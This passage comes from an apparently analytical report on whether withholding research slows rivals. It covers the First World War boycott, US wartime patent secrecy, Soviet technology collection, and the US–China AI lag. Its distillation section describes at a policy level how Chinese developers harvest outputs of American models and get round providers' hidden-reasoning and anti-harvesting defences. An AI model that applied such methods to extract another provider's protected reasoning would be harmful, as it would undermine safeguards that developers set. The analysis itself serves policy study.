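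The appeal seems to be holding so far. BBC Science Focus reports that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says that a Chinese project and a European one have since been scaled back or abandoned. It is unclear how much the appeal contributed, since some of the projects may have run out of money or proved too hard. The absence of known groups is also weak evidence that no state is working in secret, since a state can hide its laboratories, as the Soviet Union did for years.

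But a state would gain little from cheating, because it could not easily protect its own people, crops and livestock from a mirror bacterium. That would make the organism even less useful as a weapon than a flu virus. The 2024 appeal also came before anyone had made a mirror bacterium, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their experiments in 2011 and needed to publish them.

Researchers give up little for now by complying with the appeal not to build mirror cells. Chemists continue to make larger mirror-image molecules, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, so they might make longer-lasting drugs. The chemists publish their methods, and each advance makes a mirror cell easier to build for anyone who ignores the appeal.

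## Measuring what scientists lose when foreign research is closed to them

Nobody can rerun the Soviet bomb project without the Smyth report, or Biopreparat without Western journals, so any estimate of what those programmes gained from reading them is partly a guess. Economists can do a little better with the two world wars, which cut thousands of scientists and inventors off from information at known dates. Some had relied on that information far more than others, and comparing how the two groups fared afterwards gives a rough measure of the loss. These people worked in universities and companies, though, not in secret programmes. The best figures for a secret programme come from Soviet records of the Western technology that Moscow collected.

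### The First World War and the boycott

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when the First World War split science into two camps. German scientists had won more than 40% of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. After the summer of 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and scientists in Germany and Austria-Hungary (the Central camp) struggled to get each other's work. Allied scientists prolonged the split after the war to punish German colleagues who had publicly supported the German army. They founded the International Research Council, which shut Central scientists out of Allied associations and many international conferences until 1926.

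Harvard's librarians stamped each journal issue when it arrived, so the delays are on record:

| Journal | Before the war | 1917 | Early 1920s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* (Germany) | 26 days | about 500 days | about 100 days |
| *Comptes Rendus* (France) | 21 days | about 45 days | about 21 days |
| *Nature* (Britain) | 10 days | 27 days | about 19 days |

Scientists also lost personal contact. They held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918. No German delegates attended the world congresses of mathematicians in 1920 or 1924.

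After 1914, the share of references to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to references to research done at home. Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers much as before, which suggests that they left out the new ones because they had not seen them, rather than because they refused to cite the enemy.

To find out whether this hurt their own research, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on the enemy camp with fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' references to the best papers went to the other camp, mostly to Germany. For American biologists the figure was 6%. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so if the biochemists' output fell further, the missing German papers are a likely reason. The full comparison covers 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. In simplified form, the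 equation is

Yᵢₜ = β · Rᵢ · Postₜ + αᵢ + γₜ + controls + error

Yᵢₜ is the number of papers that scientist i published in year t, and Rᵢ is the pre-war share of references in the scientist's field and country that went to the other camp's best papers. Postₜ is 1 after 1914 and 0 before. The terms αᵢ and γₜ control for each scientist's usual output and for anything that affected everyone in a given year, such as the general wartime decline in research. The coefficient β measures the extra loss among scientists who had relied on the enemy's research.

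American biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than expected from the biologists' record. Physicists in Italy, who relied unusually heavily on the other camp's research, had an estimated loss of 55% compared with a field that took all its best papers from home. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also introduced fewer new technical words, including words that later appeared in American patents. Their chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell by an amount roughly equal to the pre-war chance, although that estimate is based on only 234 nominated scientists.

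The war could have hurt these scientists in other ways, but the results held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for war deaths, searched more than 6,500 obituaries, and repeated the analysis without chemists, many of whom had gone to work on poison gas. One remaining doubt is that the scientists who had relied on enemy research had still not caught up by 1930, though German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war by 1927. Either a few lost years did lasting damage or something besides missing papers was holding those fields back. Another doubt is that scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have lost output, though about half as much, and in the main results the difference between the two groups is not statistically clear.

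For a secret weapons programme, the most relevant result may be that the best scientists' output fell the most. The drop in the number of papers published was 5 to 15 times as large for scientists with above-median output as for the rest, partly because they had been publishing more to begin with. A government that badly wants a weapon will recruit such scientists, and the study gives good reason to doubt that they would do just as well without foreign papers.

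But the study counts original discoveries, and a programme that is behind mostly has to repeat what has already worked elsewhere. It can also put a hundred people on a missing step that a university professor would have to abandon. The war cut scientists off from conferences, visits and letters as well as journals. A secret programme has little of that contact to lose, so a publication restriction would take less from it, though it would still remove one of the programme's few sources apart from its spies.

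The losses came mainly from a small number of papers. Reliance on the top 1% of the enemy's papers, ranked by citations, did more than twice as much harm as the same amount of reliance on the top 3%. In principle, withholding a few papers could do most of the damage to a rival. But Iaria and colleagues identified the top 1% by counting almost a century of citations, and an editor has to decide whether to withhold a paper before anyone has cited it. Even the physicists who published on neptunium in 1940 did not see that their letter was relevant to bombs.

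The boycott also hurt the people who organised it. Citations fell somewhat more steeply among Allied scientists than among those they were trying to punish.

### American inventions under secrecy orders

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured what a country lost by imposing a government restriction. Inventors normally get a patent in exchange for publishing how their invention works. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could instead suspend an application and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The applicant could not appeal and, from 1941, risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for disclosing the invention.

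The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War, roughly one for every 25 applications. Among the patents Gross could trace, the orders covered 45% of applications in cryptography, 38% in radar and 29% in synthetic resins and rubber. One reviewer said he asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the enemy could use the information. Officials could lift an order if the enemy turned out to have comparable technology, a criterion close to Shevlane and Dafoe's test of counterfactual possession. They seldom did, because their "natural tendency" was to "play it safe". In November 1945, the government lifted nearly all the orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most on nuclear energy.

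Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Gross therefore used the programme's sudden end, which meant that an invention from 1940 might have stayed hidden for five years, but one from early 1945 for only some months. He compared secret patents with open patents of the same year and technical class, then looked at whether the gap changed with the length of secrecy. The same test on about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed and left open showed no such pattern, so the secrecy itself was the likely cause.

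Longer secrecy reduced later invention, but only in part of the sample. Among firms without a contract from the government's wartime research agency, secret patents filed in 1945, which stayed secret for less time, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the open patents of each year. The difference appeared mainly in inventions that followed three or four years later, then faded. Inventors had apparently missed one round of improvements and then carried on. Patents didn't list citations until 1947, so the data cannot show what happened during the war.

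Some firms gave up on the affected fields. A firm was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in a field in 1946–50 if the government had made all of its wartime patents there secret, rather than almost none. For small firms, those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, the gap was 67 points. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms reacted less even though they are usually better placed to rely on trade secrets. Product catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont in 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the new technical terms from secret patents, but about one in ten of those from other chemical patents.

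The total loss to American invention is unknown and may have been small. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war.

Gross also tested whether the secrecy orders kept inventions secret. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents, including nearly 100 from secret patents, and tracked their use in other patents and in the millions of books scanned by Google. Relative to words from open patents, words from secret patents were no more common until 1945 than they had been before the war. Their use jumped once the orders ended.

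This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of print, but not that they kept foreign governments from learning about them. Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of his sample. If he had included them, the secrecy would presumably have looked just as effective, because Klaus Fuchs's reports to Moscow left no trace in American books. The study also doesn't address whether Germany or Japan would have used the inventions or already had something similar.

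Gross's findings do suggest that secrecy need not do much harm inside a secret programme. He found no loss of later invention among the government's research contractors. They could ask permission to show a secret invention to reliable people who needed it, such as a military supplier, and they already had a customer. The losses were among outsiders, particularly small firms. A well-funded programme in a closed state could copy this arrangement and lose little by its own secrecy, provided that it let its scientists talk to each other. Such programmes often don't allow this. Beria, for example, refused to let Sakharov's group see the reports from Fuchs.

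### What the Soviet Union collected

In the early 1980s some American officials wanted tighter controls on university research because they thought the Soviet Union was using it to build weapons. A panel led by the physicist Dale Corson examined the issue in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The report's introduction describes an argument, almost the reverse of Independence, that closed societies find it hard to nurture science, so the Soviet Union could not have narrowed the gap with the West without absorbing Western technology.

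The panel did not find universities to blame. *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*, a newspaper report of the time, describes Corson's meeting with the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Some of Weinberger's staff had told him that a great deal was flowing from universities to the Soviet Union, but Corson said there was "simply no evidence for that". His panel thought the United States would protect its lead better by continuing to advance quickly than by security measures that might stop American scientists talking to each other. It did think a small area of work deserved limited restrictions short of classification.

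Three years later the Pentagon published an account that seems to contradict this. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* reported that Moscow was obtaining thousands of pieces of Western equipment a year and many tens of thousands of classified, proprietary and unclassified documents. It claimed that virtually every Soviet military research project benefited, and that there were more than 5,000 such projects a year by the early 1980s. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, American intelligence had identified well over 400,000 technical documents in total.

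The heads of the Soviet defence industries chose the Western items they wanted, and the Military Industrial Commission passed their lists to the intelligence services along with money to pay for them. *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons* compares the commission to a mail-order catalogue store. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a state committee first tried to get new technology by open or legal means, including scientific exchange agreements, and turned to the intelligence services if that failed.

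Corson's panel and the Pentagon can both be right, because they answered different questions. The panel asked how much came out of universities and ordinary scientific exchange, while the Pentagon counted documents from every source. Besides research papers, unclassified documents can include equipment manuals, contractors' reports and drawings that nobody thought to protect. The government's plans fit this reading. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that one of the government's main targets would be what Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, called "sloppy handling of documents and blueprints" in the defence industry.

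The number of documents is also a poor measure of their value. One stolen guidance system could matter more than many journals, and collectors with quotas will send home many documents that nobody reads. But Corson's panel may have known too little. When the Pentagon published its report, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called the Soviet effort "vastly greater" than anyone had previously believed. The lack of evidence in 1982 therefore means less than it seems to, although the 1985 figures do not show that universities were an important source either.

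The Pentagon's figures also call for caution. The New York Times (1985) reported that they came largely from internal Soviet documents assessing the collection programme, which makes them far better than outside guesses. But officials who spent money on collecting had a strong incentive to tell their superiors that it had helped, and because the Pentagon wanted stricter controls, it had no reason to discount their claims.

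Even so, these are the only figures here that directly describe a well-funded secret programme, and they are hard to reconcile with Independence. Soviet weapons designers constantly used foreign material. But according to Soviet figures reported by the Los Angeles Times, it led to new projects in only 5% of cases and raised the technical level in 66%. Foreign technology seems mostly to have improved weapons that Soviet designers would have built anyway.

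The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* makes a similar judgement about battlefield weapons. It says the Soviet Union had a strong technology base that could have supported much of their development, but suggests that Western technology probably filled gaps in a few areas, such as smart weapons, electro-optics and signal processing. A restriction would have hurt most in those areas, and much less where Soviet engineers already had a workable design.

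This evidence shows that a closed state is likely to send spies after material it can no longer get openly, but not how long Soviet projects would have taken without the documents. Spying costs more than open collection and may bring in less. Bryen expected export controls to push the Soviet Union towards more espionage, which he thought usually yielded less than buying or diverting whole systems. Given the Soviet collection effort, spies would very likely replace some of what a restriction took away, but there is no evidence that they would replace all of it, as they do in the last row of the worked example.

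### The 1985 directive and the rules of 2026

In September 1985, within days of the Pentagon's report, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It set the rule Shea described in 2004, that federally funded fundamental research stays unrestricted unless the government classifies it. The directive also allows restrictions that Congress has written into law.

NSDD-189 followed the Corson panel's general advice but left out the small middle category of research that the panel had wanted to put under limited restrictions. A choice between open and classified is easier for scientists to follow but harder to apply to a paper like Fouchier's on bird flu, where the government wanted to withhold only some details.

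The directive seems to be still in force, and its distinction still shapes American policy in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* separates fundamental research from classified research and later development work. But the open category is now subject to more regulation. Research-security policies apply mainly to federally funded research that scientists would normally publish, and they largely control who may take part in it.

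The clearest examples concern military funding. The Pentagon keeps a list, known as the Section 1286 list, of foreign institutions it considers a risk. According to the AAU, an association of research universities, the defence act for 2025 bars the department from funding universities that conduct fundamental research with institutions on the list. The act for 2026 extends the limits on funding for such collaborations. In January 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, announced further steps against foreign influence and theft in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. AIP reported that officials from several agencies have told Congress that research security is as high a priority under President Trump as it was under President Biden. Democrats questioned them about cuts to research security staff and programmes.

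These laws are consistent with NSDD-189 because they let researchers publish their results. The July 2026 policy on dangerous biology is less clearly consistent with it, since the policy can limit what researchers share without classifying anything.

Critics want the government to go back to deciding which information needs protection. The Federation of American Scientists argues that prosecutors have struggled to show in court that scientists who hid their foreign ties were also spying. It says China has used the failed cases to turn academics and Asian Americans against the government. The Federation proposes matching security measures to the risk of each research activity and identifying national security information more clearly, so that laws such as the Espionage Act can work.

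That would bring back the problem of recognising a dangerous result early enough, but it would at least limit what a rival can read. The rules on collaboration mostly limit what a rival can learn by working alongside Americans. For building gas centrifuges, that kind of experience was often more valuable than drawings. But when a paper contains most of what a skilled reader needs, the rules do little, because a scientist at a listed Chinese university can still download it the day it appears.

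## Frontier AI laboratories stop publishing while Chinese laboratories follow

The leading American AI companies no longer publish most of what a competitor would want to know about their best models, and they withhold more than any research-security rule requires. Many Chinese companies publish their methods and give their models away, even though they work under a closed state. Their models have stayed within about seven months of the American ones.

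Developers make language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, its developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. The result is a file of billions of numbers called weights or parameters. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download and run that file. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

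### From GPT-2 to trade secrets

AI researchers began arguing about publication before their models could do much harm. OpenAI said in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In 2019 it tried releasing GPT-2 in stages. It withheld the full model in February, put out successively larger versions, and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

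Shevlane and Dafoe took up the question behind this experiment, whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. Computer security experts often favour disclosing a software flaw, because the maker can then fix it and send the fix to users. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI researchers could follow the same rule, because nobody can send out a fix that makes readers immune to convincing fake news.

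In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method. The company cited competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each counted, but competition alone would have been enough. The Paris physicists refused to keep quiet in 1939 partly because they might lose their funding if others published first. An AI company earns money from its model and very little from its papers, so it gains by keeping quiet. Nobody has to ask journal editors to hold its papers back, as Breit did with the physicists' work.

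Other companies followed. A speaker in the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* recalled that a few years earlier, open papers had covered nearly everything about pre-training. By 2025, outsiders did not know exactly how many parameters the leading models had. Meta argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 it was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed and offer open versions "eventually", according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

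*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, finds that China's frontier laboratories have published details of their models, with some exceptions, while the top American models are proprietary.

### How long an AI secret lasts

Secrecy has not given any of the American companies a lasting lead over the others. The San Diego speaker noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic kept overtaking each other throughout 2025, despite their trade secrets. But they hire each other's staff, and all three can afford to run large numbers of experiments, so their experience is weak evidence of how secrecy affects a poorer rival on another continent.

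Epoch AI describes two episodes that are more useful. In the first, DeepMind showed in late 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but it disclosed the design only in outline. Within seven months a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, without knowing AlphaFold 2's exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. On one measure of accuracy RoseTTAFold scored about 80%, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method on the day the academics published theirs, so nobody knows how long they would have needed to match AlphaFold 2 without it.

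The other episode began in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Within months, several other laboratories had their own reasoning models, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to develop one.

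Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which once one laboratory succeeds, others know the effort is worthwhile and put more into it. Smyth thought other countries had learned much the same thing about the bomb from Hiroshima. A company that sells its models can't avoid encouraging others in this way, whatever it leaves out of its papers. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. DeepSeek's managers were then also considering nuclear fusion and air taxis.

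So when a skilled rival can see that something works, hiding the method seems to delay the rival by months. But the imitators in both cases started from a large body of published science. Google's researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. If Google had kept it secret, Chinese laboratories might have lost years, but so would OpenAI. The companies started withholding their methods only after the most valuable paper was public, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Zippe's reports.

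### The seven-month lag

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other estimates from 2026 are mostly close to this. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, puts the lag at six and a half months, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts it at three to six months. NDTV describes a British government study that found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. That study tested skill at cyberattacks, so its figures may not hold for AI in general. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months.

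The much-quoted figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index compares the best American and Chinese models' scores on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the lower score, but the percentage means little because the zero point on Arena's scale is arbitrary. A 39-point lead on this kind of scale implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

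Measuring the gap in months has its own problems. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones. The usual figures are backward-looking and measure how long ago American models performed as well as Chinese models do now. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese companies will need to match today's best American model. It has to be forecast, and it could be longer if they are short of chips. The measured gap also jumps whenever a company releases a model. If AI progress speeds up everywhere, the same difference in ability equals fewer months, even though no one has caught up.

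China's lag apparently did not grow after American companies stopped publishing their methods in 2023, and USCC found that the gap "narrowed dramatically in 2025". The lag should have grown if American papers had been China's main source, so this counts against any claim that withholding papers slowed China a great deal. It doesn't show that withholding them had no effect, because Chinese companies were meanwhile learning from American models in other ways, and their own research was improving.

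### Sixteen times the computing power

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to work out how far behind Chinese AI would be without American help. It relied mainly on figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.

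IFP estimates that Chinese companies shorten their lag by about 6.5 months through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The remaining lag is 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's figure of seven.

The conversion from computing power to time works by doublings. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power)

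Recovering 6.5 months is therefore worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The close fit depends on the figures used. ChinaTalk itself would add two months to the lag, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Epoch AI's essay uses a computing gap of about tenfold between individual companies. The table subtracts the actual lag from the lead that computing power predicts.

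| American advantage in computing | Predicted lead | Actual lag | Left for distillation and everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 7 months | 3.8 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 9 months | 1.8 months |

Only the first row can accommodate nearly all of IFP's 6.5 months. ChinaTalk nonetheless suspects that the total benefit is larger than 6.5 months, because Chinese companies also gain from theft, blog posts and training material that gets cheaper before they buy it. If Chinese companies are really nine months behind and American help saves them at least 6.5 months, they would be more than 15 months behind without it. Their shortage of computing power explains only 13 of those months.

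Poorer methods could explain the rest. IFP's 13 months is the lead that computing power alone should produce, which seems to assume that both sides' methods are equally good. If Chinese methods needed twice as much computation for the same result, the effect would be the same as having half the chips, and the formula would add 3.25 months. So American secrecy may be delaying Chinese laboratories by a few months that the calculation doesn't count. These numbers are much too rough to show whether secrecy has that effect or none at all. Nobody has estimated how many months the published papers are worth.

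The evidence on distillation is also thin. IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on the outputs of R1. Epoch AI looked at the same experiments and found that the savings in computation varied with the test, from several times on hard science questions to at least a hundredfold on mathematics problems. It guesses that, across a broad set of skills, distillation shrinks a tenfold computing gap by "several times" without closing it. That is compatible with IFP's factor of four, but both are guesses from much the same data.

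### Learning from a model instead of a paper

Withholding a paper does little to stop distillation, because a Chinese company can ask an American model millions of questions, record the answers and train its own model on them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry with Beijing's encouragement, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

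American companies have an interest in making distillation look decisive. Anthropic wants the US government to act against it and close loopholes in the chip rules, and claims that the United States could then secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) counters that distillation is a widely accepted technique. It is certainly common. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

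Some researchers think the effect of distillation is exaggerated. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from a frontier model give a new reasoning model a very good start, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefit varies sharply by skill and is greatest where a laboratory has not built its own training process. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came too close to the leading American models for distillation alone to explain its performance.

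Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven reports two explanations. One is that he feared punishment from Washington. The other, from the Chinese outlet LatePost, is that he thought copying Anthropic's model Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. If ByteDance keeps pace with its Chinese competitors under the ban, IFP's estimate will look too high.

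In 2026, American companies began hiding more of their models' reasoning and trying harder to detect mass collection of their models' outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) also expresses doubt that technical measures alone will change the incentive to distil.

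ChinaTalk describes how Chinese developers can still learn from American models. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When an American model writes software on a customer's machine, the customer sees each step, even if the reasoning behind it is hidden. A Chinese developer can run the resulting code to check that it works, then train on it.

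If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to say why, because Washington tightened the rules on renting chips abroad at about the same time. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has allegedly delayed its releases because it lost access to advanced chips. That delay would have nothing to do with distillation or papers.

Chips are probably the tightest limit on Chinese companies. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. It describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented American chips and bring it home. A laboratory without chips is in something like Kurchatov's position in 1945, when he had a bomb design but not enough uranium.

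Chips also affect how useful a paper is to its readers. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a rival's invention on the day of its release might still need about three months to train a model that used it, and in practice it would first have to find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get the answers from American papers or gossip.

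People also carry know-how, as the German centrifuge engineers did in Iraq. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States, but such returns are less common than these examples suggest. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Salaries at Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of those at American ones.

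Where the help comes from makes no difference to Independence. If Saif Khan, a researcher quoted by Hindustan Times, is right that the lag would almost double without distillation, China's AI companies clearly do not advance regardless of what others do. The source of the help does matter a great deal for publication policy, because the American companies withheld the papers but kept selling the models. Withholding papers costs them little. Anthropic's new defences might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, and refusing to sell its best models would presumably cost much more.

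### Chinese papers and American readers

AI research now also flows from closed countries to open ones, the reverse of what the opening argument assumes. When DeepSeek released R1, it published a paper explaining how it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. OpenAI had kept its own method for o1 secret. DeepSeek also described approaches that had failed, so any laboratory could learn from them. Soviet physicists, by contrast, lost years on the "tube" because nobody told them the American version did not work.

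American researchers use the work that Chinese laboratories publish. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China’s AI Researchers*, an article by Stanford students, describes a popular course on reinforcement learning that allowed only Alibaba's Qwen models in final projects. A researcher at a leading AI company told the students that many of the exciting papers on training models with human feedback were coming from China. The *South China Morning Post* reported that the American company Thinking Machines had used a Moonshot model, among others, to generate early training data for its own model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Epoch AI says that big AI companies still follow the academic literature and can copy whatever open laboratories discover.

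The exchange is probably unequal. Epoch AI thinks companies with more computing power have made most of the major inventions, including reasoning models. DeepSeek's best-known contributions mostly make models cheaper to train or run. American companies can use those too, and they have more chips to apply them to. USCC finds that openness also speeds up work among Chinese laboratories. They can build on one another's results, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must each work out what the other two already know. American secrecy may therefore slow American companies too, though nobody has measured by how much.

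Companies in a closed state can release their work openly, but the state can stop them. In the autumn of 2026 Beijing proposed new export controls that alarmed foreign users of Chinese models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is not shutting off the supply for now but is "making clear that it can". Some companies are already more selective about what they release. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba gives away most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

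If Beijing did stop Chinese laboratories from releasing papers and models, American universities and start-ups would lose most, because they rely on models they can download and modify. The leading American companies would lose some useful papers. An American restriction would not have directly caused these losses, but each government that closes its research gives the other a reason to do the same.

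### What outsiders know about secret projects

Chinese AI work extends beyond the companies. In written testimony for a congressional committee in April 2026, Chan said that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defence and attack. Some of the military research is published openly. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on published Chinese work about adapting distillation for the armed forces.

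There is no good public evidence of a secret state project to build a frontier model, but that is weak reassurance, because Biopreparat ran for some 15 years before Pasechnik described it to the British. A secret project would need many advanced chips, though, and China does not have enough for the companies it already has. The state could take over the companies' chips and engineers, but the project would then probably start about as far behind American laboratories as the companies are. It would also have everything the companies had learned from American models, and its engineers could read American papers as easily as the companies' engineers do.

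Many Americans fear that China has a hidden advantage, and Qian argues that this fear often comes from treating government plans as achievements. The Chinese government calls data a strategic asset, for example, but Chinese companies have little reason to share theirs, and laboratories in both countries mostly pre-train on the same Western internet. Her argument is persuasive about the advantages people usually name, but neither it nor any measurement of published models can rule out a programme that nobody has heard of.

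### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 a legal mistake nearly cut some of China's largest technology companies off from NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference. A foundation in San Diego runs the conference, which brings together tens of thousands of researchers each year. The Wire China reports that Chinese researchers presented more papers than Americans at the 2025 meeting, and that Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor.

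On 23 March the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook with a link to a broad American sanctions database. The handbook implied that the conference would not review or publish papers from any institution listed there, including dozens of Chinese ones such as Huawei and SenseTime. Four days later the organisers reversed the decision and apologised. They said they had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

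Even after the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential official body, still refused to count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when it assessed scientists. Chinese professional bodies had already withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. One Chinese scientist who had helped to run the conference said that many colleagues would not submit papers, for fear that it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. National bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make their events more competitive.

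The original rule would have been a perverse way to slow Chinese AI. It restricted what Chinese companies could publish at an American-run conference but left them free to read everything others presented there. Americans would have seen less of the Chinese companies' research. The Allied boycott of German science after 1918 had the same flaw, and its organisers lost at least as much as their targets.

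The dispute sped up a separation that had already begun. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, found that joint AI research between the two countries peaked in 2019. American scientists told The Wire China that they worried about giving talks at Chinese universities and now received few applications from Tsinghua or Peking University. Scientists in each country can still read the other's papers, but they are losing the contact through which they learn which results are reliable and what foreign laboratories are working on next.

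### Secrets that a machine could rediscover

AI may also shorten the time that technical secrets last. In a lecture published on 13 November 2026, Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, argued that secrecy will become a less effective defence, as reported in ITmedia's Japanese article *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*. According to the article, as AI automates scientific research, a company or government could use it to develop a rival's technology without stealing it, and AI systems have already reached some unpublished scientific findings by themselves.

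A capable model that has read everything published in the neighbouring fields could presumably do what the three young physicists did in the Livermore experiment, but faster. Any government able to run such a model could try to work out many secrets at once. Over time, a secret programme would need other people's results less.

But rediscovery works best when the hard part is thinking. Much of what AI companies now hide is closer to the practical know-how that Pakistan's centrifuge engineers lacked. The companies learn which training methods work at a large scale by running expensive experiments, and Epoch AI reports that experiments use most of their computing power. A model can propose many methods quickly, but someone still has to test them on chips.

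At least at first, the companies with the best models and the most chips would rediscover others' secrets soonest, and in 2026 those companies are American. A Chinese laboratory could do the same with an American model if it had access to one, or with an open-weight Chinese model a few months later.

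## Proposals to restrict AI research, or to open it, under an agreement

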